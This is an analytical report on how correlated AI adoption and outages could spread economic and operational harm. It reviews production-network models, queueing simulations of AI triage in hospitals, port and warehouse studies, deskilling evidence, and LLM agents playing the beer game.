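In *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance*, Nakano and Nishimura (2026) measured how much complementary inputs reduce US productivity on average. They divided the economy into 174 industries and estimated each one's elasticity from yearly prices and spending. The average was 0.49, and 86% of industries were below one. They then drew 10,000 sets of random productivity shocks, with good and bad ones equally likely, and calculated each set's effect on the whole economy. The shocks lowered economy-wide productivity by 2.3% on average, but would have cancelled out if every elasticity had been one.

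About half of each shock remains after a year in their model, so the 2.3% effect builds up until productivity is 4.8% lower, and then stays at that level. It does not lower growth by 2.3 points every year. Firms also invest less, and output ends up about 7% lower than it would be with elasticities of one.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Nakano and Nishimura also give a formula for an economy with a single industry:

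average loss = ½ × a ÷ (1 − a)² × (1 − σ) × τ²

Here a is the share of costs spent on goods from other firms, σ is the elasticity, and τ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. With a and σ at 0.5 and τ at 2.5%, the average in the data, the loss is 0.03%. The full model's loss is about 70 times as large. Part of the gap may come from a few very unstable industries, because the loss rises with the square of τ. The value of τ ranges from 0.5% in some services to 23% in some commodity and energy industries.

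Another part may come from the 14% of industries with an estimated elasticity of zero or less. A negative elasticity means that firms buy relatively more of an input when its price rises, which a firm minimizing its costs would not do. Nakano and Nishimura kept these estimates so that the model would reproduce the data as they are. The simulated economy is also about twice as volatile as the real one, with a standard deviation of 1.1% for economy-wide productivity shocks against 0.5% in the historical series. For these reasons, the size of their result is much less certain than its sign.

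Other choices lower the estimate, and these matter more for the study of failures. The shocks to different industries are independent, which rules out a fault that many industries share. Nakano and Nishimura also average only over cases in which the economy keeps working. In the one-industry version, with a and σ at 0.5, no set of prices can balance supply and demand once productivity falls below a quarter of its normal level, because making the inputs would use up more than the economy can produce. Leaving out such cases is sensible when estimating a yearly average, but they are the subject of a study of systemic risk.

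Longer supply chains make the loss larger. When Nakano and Nishimura cut the share of costs that every industry spends on its own labour and capital by a tenth, the permanent loss, measured in consumption, rose from 7.1% to 7.4%. A hospital that replaces some of its clerks with an AI service from another company slightly lengthens the economy's supply chains.

### The first days of a shortage

Even a model with a very low elasticity may not describe the first days of a shortage, because it still assumes that prices rise until supply equals demand and that every worker has something to do. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, argue that a real shortage wastes resources in a way that no choice of elasticity can reproduce. Contracts stop prices from adjusting, firms cannot quickly find other suppliers, and workers are idle while products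 remain unfinished.

Computer chips are their main example. Buyers spend about $500 billion a year on chips, which go into final goods worth about $5 trillion. If chipmakers become 5% less productive, the long-run cost is about $25 billion, as Hulten's theorem predicts, because buyers pay somewhat more for their chips. In the short run, if there are 5% fewer chips, 5% of the goods that need them can't be made, which costs about $250 billion. Between the short and long run, prices start to adjust and the remaining chips go to the most valuable products.

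Elliott and Jackson quote a 2013 speech in which the economist Larry Summers mocked the long-run reasoning. He imagined economists explaining that losing 80% of the electricity supply could not reduce output by more than 3%, because electricity is only 4% of the economy. He said most people would see that "when there wasn't any electricity, there wasn't really going to be much economy."

The $250 billion is an upper limit, which Elliott and Jackson calculate by multiplying the fall in supply by the total value of all final goods that use the input at any stage. The loss is smaller if some manufacturers buy from an unaffected supplier or use a method that doesn't need the input. The loss reaches the limit when every producer of the input suffers the same shock and all manufacturers depend on the input in the same way. Correlated adoption of AI creates these conditions, since one fault can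 stop a tool at every firm that might otherwise have taken over the work.

Firms can also go bankrupt because of a problem at another firm. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (Como, Fagnani and colleagues, 2026) models firms that place orders and take out loans before they know what shocks will come. Although all elasticities in the model are one, the damage from a shock to one industry no longer matches that industry's share of GDP, because firms can't change their plans in time. An industry can default when the shocks that reach it from its suppliers are larger than its own, and its default can lead to others. For example, a drug wholesaler with no AI could go bankrupt after an outage at the hauliers it relies on. The result is theoretical, and Como and colleagues do not estimate how often such defaults would happen.

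### Simulating the failure of one firm

Industry models treat all firms in an industry as alike, but breakdowns usually start at particular firms. With a map of which firms buy from which, researchers can simulate these failures directly. They hold one firm's output at zero and recalculate the output of every other firm, which can produce no more than its remaining supplies allow and no more than its remaining customers will buy. The reductions spread to those firms' own suppliers and customers, so the researchers repeat the calculation until nothing changes. The total loss, as a share of the economy's output, is the failed firm's economic systemic risk index. The researchers repeat this procedure for each firm separately.

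No complete map of the links between American firms exists, so Bhattathiripad and Veetil built a substitute in the September 2026 version of *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks*. They used two public tables, one of trade between industries and one of the number of firms of each size in each industry. Their program linked firms at random, with links more likely between large firms and between industries that trade heavily. It then spread each firm's spending over its suppliers as evenly as the tables allowed. The resulting network has 6.46 million firms and 340 million links. They tested the method on Japan, where researchers have mapped the real network, and got about the same number of firms with very many customers.

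Most simulated firm failures in the American network have almost no effect on national output. Among the most dangerous 0.1% of firms, about 6,500, each failure reduces output by 0.09% on average. A firm's size poorly predicts the damage its failure does. Bhattathiripad and Veetil fitted the best rising curve from sales to damage, and the typical error was still 46% of the spread between firms. The number of customers predicted damage less well than sales did, and a score for the firm's industry did no better than assigning every firm the average.

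Because the links are random, the simulation can show that some small firms will be critical, but not which ones. It also leaves out local patterns in real trade, such as groups of firms that all deal with each other.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil also found that maps with too few firms, or with only the main suppliers, overstate the risk by ten times or more among the most dangerous firms. Most of the overstatement seems to come from having too few firms. Each firm in a 10,000-firm network stands for about 650 real American firms, so each simulated failure represents the failure of hundreds of businesses. When they kept all 6.46 million firms but deleted every link worth less than 1% of the buyer's spending, the losses among the most dangerous firms rose by a factor of only 1.8. Small links matter because they give buyers alternative suppliers. Their earlier simulation of a 12-step shutdown,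 in which output sometimes fell almost to nothing, used only about 10,000 firms and probably exaggerated the danger.

### Evidence from real networks

Hungarian firms report the value-added tax on their sales to each other, so the tax records show which firms actually supply which others. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) used these records to map the supply links among 91,595 firms. In its simulation, 32 firms each put about 23% of national output at risk, while 99.8% of firms each put less than 1% at risk.

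Size predicts the risk of most Hungarian firms fairly well, but it does not predict risk among the 32 most dangerous firms, the largest of which are about 10,000 times as big as the smallest. About two-thirds of the 32 form a core of manufacturers, energy companies and similar firms that depend on each other so closely that when one fails, all of them fail. The rest supply the core, and some are small. Only 20 of the 32 firms on the 2016 list were still on it in 2017, so a regulator would have to update the list constantly.

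Diem and colleagues also tested whether industry-level data could replace firm-level data. In three simulations, they cut the output of an industry that makes electronic components by 18%. Every firm lost 18% in the first, a single firm stopped completely in the second, and a different firm lost 59% of its output in the third. The effects on other industries differed so much that those hit unusually hard in one of the single-firm simulations tended to be hit only lightly in the other.

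*Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (2023) uses an invented economy of five industries to show why equal losses in one industry can affect another industry differently. Two firm failures each remove 25% of the same industry's output. One leaves the fifth industry's output unchanged, and the other cuts it by 33%, because the two firms had different customers.

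A loss of 23% is much larger than any loss in the main American simulation. Hungary's economy is smaller, so each firm makes up a larger share of it. But the bigger reason is probably that Diem and colleagues assume every physical input a manufacturer buys is essential, so the lack of one part can halt a factory.

### Why the results depend on substitution

Bhattathiripad and Veetil ran their simulation with two settings. In the milder one, buyers can freely replace 99% of their suppliers, and the other 1%, chosen at random, have an elasticity of 0.5. In the harsher one, any supplier that receives at least 5% of a buyer's spending is essential, and the buyer stops if that supplier fails. The table shows the average loss of national output when one of the most dangerous 0.1% of firms fails.

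| Country | Most suppliers replaceable | No replacement for main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.09% | 1.3% |
| Japan | 0.16% | 48% |
| United Kingdom | 0.25% | 18% |
| Australia | 0.30% | 98% |
| Finland | 0.95% | 98% |
| Denmark | 1.2% | 17% |

Both columns use the same maps, but the results for Japan differ by a factor of 300. The harsher setting can't be right for more than a short time, because under it the failure of an average Australian firm would cut national output by a fifth, and firms close every week without losses close to that size. It may be roughly accurate for some suppliers over a few hours, though.

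Some evidence suggests that firms can replace very few inputs at first and take months to find alternatives. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) summarises research showing that, after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, American subsidiaries of Japanese companies had an elasticity of substitution close to zero between imported and domestic inputs. Elliott and Jackson note that studies of quarterly data find inputs to be complements, whereas a study of the year after the earthquake found them to be weak substitutes. Economists who forecast how Germany would cope without Russian gas tried different elasticities for different time horizons.

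The results also depend on how inputs are defined. Most maps record each firm's industry rather than its products, so the program treats all firms in an industry as possible replacements for each other. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* cites a 2025 study of Japan in which Inoue and Todo defined inputs by product instead. With that change, the simulated share of firms that had to stop rose from about 11% to 23%.

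### When several firms fail together

The simulations so far stop one firm at a time, but a fault in a shared AI service could stop many at once. In *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026) simulated joint failures on a map of 86,385 firms in Ecuador, which they built from 2015 tax records.

In their model, a supplier is harder to replace when its industry has lost more of its capacity. The model measures this by dividing the supplier's normal sales by the amount the whole industry can still produce. A supplier with 5% of a healthy market is easy to replace. But if its competitors have already lost 80% of their output when it fails, its normal sales equal about a quarter of what the industry can still produce, and many of its customers will find nobody to take their orders.

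Two cargo handlers in Ecuador's seafood trade illustrate the effect. When the larger one fails, the seafood network loses 6.5% of its output, and when the smaller one fails, it loses 0.2%. When both fail, the network loses 35%, about five times the sum of the two separate losses.

Such pairs are rare. Fialkowski and colleagues tested two million random pairs of firms from the national network, and only 0.14% did more than four times as much damage together as the two firms did separately. On average, a joint failure did 0.71% more damage than the two separate failures combined. To find the exceptions, they drew 200,000 random groups of 100 or 500 firms, looked for groups whose joint failure did at least three times the expected damage, and removed one firm at a time to see which were responsible. They found 28 pairs whose joint failure stopped more than 90% of the economy, although no single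 firm in the search put more than 10% at risk. In the most extreme case, the expected loss from two firms failing was 0.36% of output, but their joint failure stopped 94%, which is 257 times as much.

Two firm failures are unlikely to shut down a country. The model leaves out inventories, imports and price changes, and its firms never find new suppliers. Fialkowski and colleagues say that the largest cascades might take months to unfold, in which case their figures are an upper limit. The mechanism is more believable than the numbers because it requires only that an industry can cover for one missing firm but not for several.

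The average over random pairs probably understates the danger from AI because a shared fault stops firms that use the same tool. Competitors have good reasons to buy the same tools, and a shared fault would then keep them from covering for each other. Joint failures of firms in different industries can also do damage. In 17 of the 32 most destructive pairs, the two firms belonged to different industries and did their harm through a third that needed both. An AI outage that stopped hauliers and drug wholesalers on the same day could harm a hospital in this way.

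### An AI provider in the network

None of these simulations would be likely to identify an AI provider as dangerous, because they base a supplier's importance largely on how much money it receives. Suppose a hospital spends 0.3% of its budget on the AI tool that sorts its patients. A map that drops links below 1% of spending would leave the provider out. In Bhattathiripad and Veetil's harsher setting, only suppliers with at least 5% of a buyer's spending can stop the buyer, so losing the tool would barely affect the simulated hospital. In the milder setting, the provider is no more likely to be treated as essential than the hospital's stationery supplier.

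The Hungarian model has a similar limitation. Diem and colleagues assume that manufacturers can do without services for a while, and that service firms, which would include hospitals and banks, can do without any single input. This is reasonable for consulting, their example, but it guarantees that no service firm appears among the 32 most dangerous firms. The model estimates how replaceable a firm is from its share of its industry, so an AI company that shares a category with thousands of other software firms looks easy to replace, although a payroll program, for example, can't replace one that triages emergency patients. Foreign providers don't appear at all, because the map covers only firms in Hungary.

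Many customers also reach the provider indirectly. The hospital may buy its tool from a medical software company, which pays an AI company for the model, and the AI company rents computers from a cloud company. The hospital's accounts show only its payment to the software company. A map of payments could still trace the chain if it kept every small link. In Bhattathiripad and Veetil's networks, links below 1% of a buyer's spending account for 88% to 99% of the connections between firms and their customers' customers.

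AI errors are harder to simulate than outages. If the same AI model gives two hospitals the same wrong advice, both go on buying and selling as usual, and the simulation records no failure. Researchers would need a second map showing which firms use which AI models, including firms that don't trade with each other.

A modeller could add an AI provider by hand, but would have to decide what its customers could still do without it. Suppose GDP is $30 trillion a year, the provider's sales equal 0.1% of GDP, its customers produce 20% of GDP, and the provider stops operating for one day.

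| Assumption about the customers | Loss of output in one day |
|---|---|
| They lose only the value of the service itself | $82 million |
| They work at 90% of their normal pace | $1.6 billion |
| They stop completely | $16 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of 200, even before any damage spreads to other firms. The top row corresponds to Elliott and Jackson's long run and the bottom row to their short-run limit. The estimates depend on how much work nurses, dispatchers and clerks can do by hand, and for how long, so a better map of suppliers would not narrow the gap.

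## Simulations of hospital and logistics workflows that use AI

Modellers who use production networks have to assume how well staff would cope in an AI outage. Operations researchers study such questions by simulating one department, port or warehouse in detail. Most of their simulations represent the workplace as a queue. The modeller specifies how often work arrives, how long each job takes, how many people do it and which jobs they take first.

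A formula gives the average wait in simple cases, but researchers use discrete-event simulation for complicated ones. The program keeps a calendar of future events, such as a patient's arrival or the end of an examination, and jumps from each event to the next. When an examination ends, the program takes the next patient from the queue, draws a random length for the new examination and adds its end time to the calendar. Researchers repeat the run with different random numbers, because a single simulated year may give unusually good results by chance.

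### Why a small slowdown can cause a long delay

Suppose a scan arrives every 12.5 minutes on average, day and night, and one radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, is always on duty. With an AI tool, each reading takes 10 minutes on average, so the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. If arrivals and reading times vary randomly, the formula is:

average wait = reading time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

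When readings take 10 minutes and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, the average scan waits 10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 minutes. If the AI tool fails and readings take 12 minutes, or 20% longer, the radiologist is busy 96% of the time and the average wait becomes 12 × 0.96 ÷ 0.04 = 288 minutes, about seven times as long.

The queue shrinks only when the radiologist reads scans faster than they arrive. The tool raises the radiologist's spare time from 4% to 20%, so a sudden rush of scans soon clears. Without it, the next rush often comes before the last one has cleared.

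| Average reading time | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 64% | 14 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 80% | 40 minutes |
| 11 minutes | 88% | 81 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 96% | 288 minutes |
| 12.4 minutes | 99.2% | about 26 hours |
| 12.5 minutes or more | 100% | grows without limit |

The same failure would hardly matter in a quieter department. If a scan arrived every 25 minutes, the average wait would rise from 7 minutes to 11.

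The formula assumes that reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which most readings are short and a few are very long. If every reading took the average time, both waits would be half as long, but the longer would still be seven times the shorter.

The 288-minute figure is a long-run average that the queue would take weeks to approach. After one full day without the tool, a new scan would wait a little over two hours on average. A model that reports only the long-run figure would therefore overstate the harm from a short outage.

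The radiologist reads about 115 scans a day with or without the tool, because in the long run the number of scans read equals the number that arrive. Measuring the department's output would show no loss, because the harm consists entirely of delay.

### A test against 11,252 real scans

Triage software in radiology looks for signs of one disease and moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue. Like many AI tools in radiology, it does not shorten readings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed a simulation called QuCAD that predicts how much sooner patients with the disease get a result with this software.

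Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared QuCAD's predictions with records from one university hospital. The team, from the FDA and the University of Chicago, studied 11,252 chest scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism (a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs), 4,694 from before the hospital introduced triage software and 6,558 from after.

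| Input to QuCAD | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Time between arriving scans, working hours | 2.17 minutes | Hospital's image archive |
| Time between arriving scans, other hours | 3.19 minutes | Hospital's image archive |
| Reading time, scan with a clot | 12.1 minutes | Gaps between the cases that trainee radiologists closed |
| Reading time, all other scans | 6.15 minutes | The same gaps |
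| Share of all scans that show a clot | 0.32% | 1,683 of 527,234 records |
| Radiologists on duty | 3 | Estimate by the department's radiologists |
| Share of clots that the software flags | 90.6% | Software's FDA filing |
| Share of other scans flagged by mistake | 0.21% | FDA filing, adjusted for scans the software does not examine |

The last two reading-time and error figures cover every scan in the queue because the same radiologists also read X-rays and other images that the software does not process. The next table gives the average time from the end of a scan to the first report for patients who had a clot.

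| | Before AI | With AI | Observed saving (95% interval) | Predicted saving (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min (23.2 to 38.1) |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min (1.8 to 2.6) |

The two rows differ because three radiologists with this workload are busy about 95% of the time in working hours and about 64% at other times, so queues are longer in working hours. Jumping a long queue saves a patient much more time than jumping a short one. This may also be why one earlier study of triage software found a saving of 12 minutes and another found no reliable saving.

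QuCAD predicted the contrast well, but the test was not very demanding, because any prediction between about 6 and 39 minutes for working hours would have fallen within the observed interval. The narrow ranges around the predictions reflect only random variation between simulated runs, not uncertainty about the inputs.

The most important input, the number of available radiologists, is also the least certain. The department's radiologists said that three or four were usually available, but the hospital's records could not confirm this. Three is a reasonable choice and gives a successful prediction. However, four is equally plausible, and it reduces the predicted saving in working hours almost to zero, contrary to the observed data.

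The data have other weaknesses. Thompson and colleagues discarded 5,327 scans, almost a third of the original set, because times entered by hand put the end of the scan after the report. They argue that this affected both periods alike. The hospital introduced the software around the end of 2019, so most of the later scans date from the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed both the patients and the workload. The results also come from a single site, and QuCAD implies that savings vary greatly between sites.

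### Several AI tools in one queue

Triage software gives radiologists no extra time to read scans, so shortening some patients' waits lengthens others'. In the example with a 40-minute average wait, suppose the software flags 10% of scans and the radiologist reads those first, after finishing the current scan. Flagged scans then wait about 9 minutes and the others about 43, and the average is still 40. If the software flags 30% of scans, the others wait about 53 minutes.

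AI triage shortens the wait for flagged patients and lengthens it for others, which is worthwhile if the flagged patients are the urgent ones. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the FDA extended the QuCAD model to departments that run several tools at once. They simulated one radiologist reading brain scans, at 30 minutes per scan, for patients who had a blocked large artery or one of two kinds of bleeding around the brain.

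A single tool that looked for blocked arteries shortened waits for patients who had them but lengthened waits for patients with bleeding. At the setting that helped the blocked-artery patients most, patients with a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering) waited up to about 15 minutes longer. At a setting that produced many more false alarms, they waited about 50 minutes longer. When Mastrianni and colleagues added a second tool for subdural bleeding, both groups had shorter waits.

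The third scenario added patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding in the space around the brain, for which the simulated hospital had no tool. Mastrianni and colleagues assumed for the exercise that this condition was more urgent than subdural bleeding. The queue still put subdural patients first because the hospital had a tool for their condition. Ranking the two tools by urgency did not help the subarachnoid patients, who stayed at the back. Some waited less only because the subdural tool flagged their scans by mistake.

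A study of each tool by itself could miss this harm, since it would measure only the time saved for the target disease. Mastrianni and colleagues checked the simulation against queueing formulas, and the two mostly agreed to within 10%, but both rest on many of the same assumptions. The evidence so far is theoretical, and no hospital data yet confirm the results for several tools used together.

The effect of an outage also depends on whether the software reorders readings or speeds them up. When triage software fails, the radiologist goes back to reading scans in order of arrival. Patients with the target disease wait longer, patients with other diseases wait less, and the average wait stays the same. When software that shortens readings fails, everyone may wait longer. If a hospital reports only that an "AI radiology tool" failed, either problem could have occurred.

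### Forecasting crowding in an emergency department

Hospitals also use AI to forecast demand. Aram, Vural and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?*, built a discrete-event simulation of a large American emergency department from records of 308,196 visits. The simulated patients arrive, register, see a nurse, wait for a treatment room and go home or to a ward. When the department becomes too crowded, managers add ten beds in hallways, bring in five temporary nurses and refuse transfers from other hospitals. These measures take three hours to arrange.

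Aram and colleagues simulated a year in a hospital department ten times with AI and ten times without it. Without AI, managers act once crowding in the waiting room passes a threshold. With AI, they act when the software predicts that crowding will pass the threshold six hours later, or when the queue has been growing for four hours and most treatment rooms are full. Acting early reduced the time the department spent above the threshold and made extreme crowding rarer, but it did not reliably shorten patients' waits.

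In Aram and colleagues' simulation, patients stayed 330.0 minutes on average, compared with 329.3 minutes for real patients. Some agreement is expected, because the simulation's treatment times came from the same hospital's records. The result shows that the model reproduces an ordinary year. Aram and colleagues excluded the COVID-19 period, the one period that might have shown how the department behaves under extreme pressure.

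The forecasting software was also trained on waiting-room counts from the simulation. Its average error was about 2.5 patients, but that was for a simplified department whose patterns never change. Real departments have epidemics and staff shortages, and the forecasts would probably be less accurate during these events, when managers need them most.

### Ports and warehouses

To reach a container at the bottom of a stack, a port crane must first move the ones above it. Import containers are hard to arrange because the port does not know when a truck will collect each one. In *Generative AI and Machine Learning Collaboration for Container Dwell Time Prediction*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn untidy descriptions of cargo and owners into standard codes, and a second model to predict how long each container would stay. In their simulation, the crane places each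 new container on the stack whose top container has the longest predicted stay.

They tested the method on 78,877 containers from Busan, South Korea, using the real times at which ships delivered them and trucks took them away. They also varied the yard's size to see how the method worked as space ran out.

| Average share of yard in use | Extra crane moves without AI | With AI forecasts | Reduction | Reduction with perfect forecasts |
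|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10,954 | 9,523 | 13.1% | 32.2% |
| 39%, close to the real yard | 34,673 | 32,032 | 7.6% | 19.6% |
| 73% | 60,672 | 59,138 | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Even a perfect forecast can't help much in a crowded container yard, because there are few free places to put a container. Triage software, by contrast, saves the most time when the queue is long. An outage during a rush would therefore cause long delays for patients with a lung clot but make little difference to the port's crane operators. How a tool's usefulness changes as a workplace fills up may matter more in a crisis than its average benefit.

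Kim and colleagues used real containers and dates but simulated the crane moves. They compared their method with a simulated version of current practice, in which the port picks places at random, but compared neither with the port's actual number of moves. When the yard overflowed, the simulation put the surplus containers in a temporary yard and stopped counting their moves, so it leaves out much of the extra work that a real overflow would cause.

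Managers in Amazon warehouses move workers between the stages of a sorting line. A bad choice at one stage can affect others, because workers have to slow down if the next stage's storage space fills. In *Learning to Staff*, Kujanpää, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained AI on 31,366 past shifts to make these decisions and tested it in simulators of the lines, which they compared with real output. In the simulators, the AI raised throughput by 2.4% compared with managers' actual decisions.

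The simulators' errors were much larger than this gain. A simulator that learned from data, the type that produced the 2.4%, missed the real total output by 15.8% on average, and a hand-built one missed it by 9.5%. Errors that affect both sides of a comparison can cancel out, but this comparison favours the AI because it reacts to whatever happens in the simulated warehouse, while the managers' decisions are replayed as they were made in the real one.

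In the same paper, an AI that merely imitated the managers' decisions, good and bad, beat them by 1.6%, which suggests how large this advantage may be. Some of that gain could come from smoothing out individual mistakes, but much of it may come from the simulator. Kujanpää and colleagues warn that the result does not show that AI outperforms managers in reality.

For comparison, *Measuring capacities in multimodal maritime port systems with anchorage queues* (2025) describes a simulation of the Port of Houston, without AI, that its developers checked against ship-tracking data. Container ships spent an average of 34.7 hours at the terminal in the simulation and 35.0 in reality. For tankers, the averages were 55.4 and 45.0 hours, an error of 23%. Even a carefully checked model can be accurate for one part of a port and inaccurate for another, so one matching average is little evidence that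 the rest of the model is accurate.

### Working without the tool

A hospital or warehouse that loses its AI needs people who can take over. In the warehouse study's hand-built simulator, throughput was 4.6% below the managers' level when nobody moved any workers, which gives a rough estimate of the loss if the tool failed and managers no longer made the decisions themselves. The danger is greater in the radiology example. If a radiologist who is out of practice needs 13 minutes for a reading instead of 12, the department can no longer keep up, and the backlog grows by more than four scans a day until the outage ends.

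Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a manual fallback counts only if it has enough staff who practise it and remain competent. The paper concerns financial firms, but the same conditions apply to hospitals. Shelby also points out that a fallback may never start, because a model whose answers slowly get worse still responds on time, and software that checks only whether the service is running will not detect the decline.

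The best-known evidence that people lose skills comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight suspicious growths in late 2021, and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

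The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they still did nearly half of their examinations without the software, so lack of practice alone does not easily explain the drop. They may have come to expect help and searched less actively.

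The AI may not have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the study did not report how long doctors inspected the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

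*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss. A Norwegian trial has since found none among 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors found more while they had the software, but the improvement did not reliably last.

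In the Norwegian trial, the doctors had stopped using AI altogether, and the results average over their whole period without it. The doctors in the Polish trial switched back and forth, so they were more like staff whose tool suddenly fails. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, it would be worst in the first days of an outage, when the backlog is also building up.

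The Norwegian trial's uncertainty range for experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. A queueing model also needs an estimate of how fast staff work without the tool, and the evidence on this is thin. Pedersen and colleagues found that doctors inspected the bowel for longer while they had the software, but the study recorded times only for examinations without biopsies or polyp removal. QuCAD's reading times all come from before the AI was introduced. That is sensible for predicting how much time a new tool will save, but using such figures to model an outage years later assumes that staff have kept all their skills.

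### Neighbours, prices and shared suppliers

Each of these simulations covers one site, or several sites that do not affect each other. In the emergency department model, managers refuse transfers when crowding is forecast, and the refused patients drop out of the simulation. In reality they stay in another hospital, which may be just as full. If all the hospitals in a region used similar forecasts during a flu epidemic, they might refuse each other's patients on the same day. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (2026) trains an AI to request ward beds before patients need them, and assumes that the hospital has an unlimited supply of them.

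In the radiology example, suppose a neighbouring hospital has the same workload and the same AI tool. If only the first hospital's tool fails and it sends a tenth of its scans to the second, the long-run average wait is about 75 minutes at both. If both tools fail, the second hospital is busy 96% of the time with its own scans, and its backlog would keep growing if it took on the extra tenth. Each hospital therefore has to keep its own scans, and the average wait at both is 288 minutes. The joint failure causes about three and a half times as much extra waiting as two separate failures.

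The models also leave out prices. The simulated emergency department always gets its five temporary nurses within three hours. After a failure at many hospitals, managers would all call the same agencies, which would raise their rates and still run out of nurses. The port and warehouse models likewise have no customers who switch to a competitor when deliveries are late.

None of these simulations includes the company that supplies the AI. The tool either works throughout a run or is absent. A modeller could easily add random outages at one hospital, but could not tell from that hospital's records how often its neighbours would fail on the same day, as many did when a faulty software update hit hospitals in July 2024. Shelby makes the same point about banks, which cannot see how many others depend on the same provider and cannot remove that risk by themselves.

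## Experiments with AI agents that run supply chains

In the simulations of wards, ports and warehouses, AI mostly sorts a queue or makes a forecast inside one organisation. Other researchers have let AI agents, programs that use a language model to decide and act on their own, place every order in a supply chain of several companies. In these controlled experiments, they can replay the same situation thirty times, or change one detail and see the effect. Modellers who want to simulate a breakdown can use the results instead of guessing how such agents behave.

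### The beer game and the bullwhip effect

Most of the experiments use some version of the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a single line. Each week, the first three order beer from the next company up the line, and the factory decides how much to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more to arrive. The team tries to keep its total cost low. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1.

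In the standard game, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on. If the retailer keeps enough beer in stock or on order to cover four weeks of sales, its target rises from 16 cases to 32 when sales double. It then orders 24 cases, 8 to replace what it sold and 16 to reach the new target. The wholesaler sees only that orders have jumped from 4 to 24. If it expects them to stay there, it orders 104 by the same rule, and the distributor then orders 504. A week later the retailer orders only 8, and the companies above it have far more beer than they can sell. This growth in order swings from retailer to factory is called the bullwhip effect.

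Real players react less violently, but many forget the beer already on its way. A player who is 10 cases short and orders 10 every week until the first delivery arrives ends up with 40. In John Sterman's 1989 experiment, players counted only about a third of what they had on order, as Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) recount in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*. The swings in orders persisted even in a later experiment in which every player knew the distribution of customer demand. Researchers measure these swings with the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. A ratio above one means that orders vary more than demand.

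### Low average costs and agent bullwhip

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put an AI agent in each of the four roles. They compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. With older models, costs were about twice those of the student teams. Newer models did better than the students without any special preparation. Costs were 33% lower with GPT-5 mini and 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B, a small model that anyone can download. In the best setup, which added a spending limit and reports of actual customer demand, costs were 80% lower.

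These averages hide large differences between runs. Each row of the table summarises 30 games with the same customer demand and the same instructions.

| Model | Average cost | Most expensive game | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

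The reported savings imply that an average student team's game cost between 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's worst game therefore cost more than the student average, while Qwen's worst game cost less than half of it.

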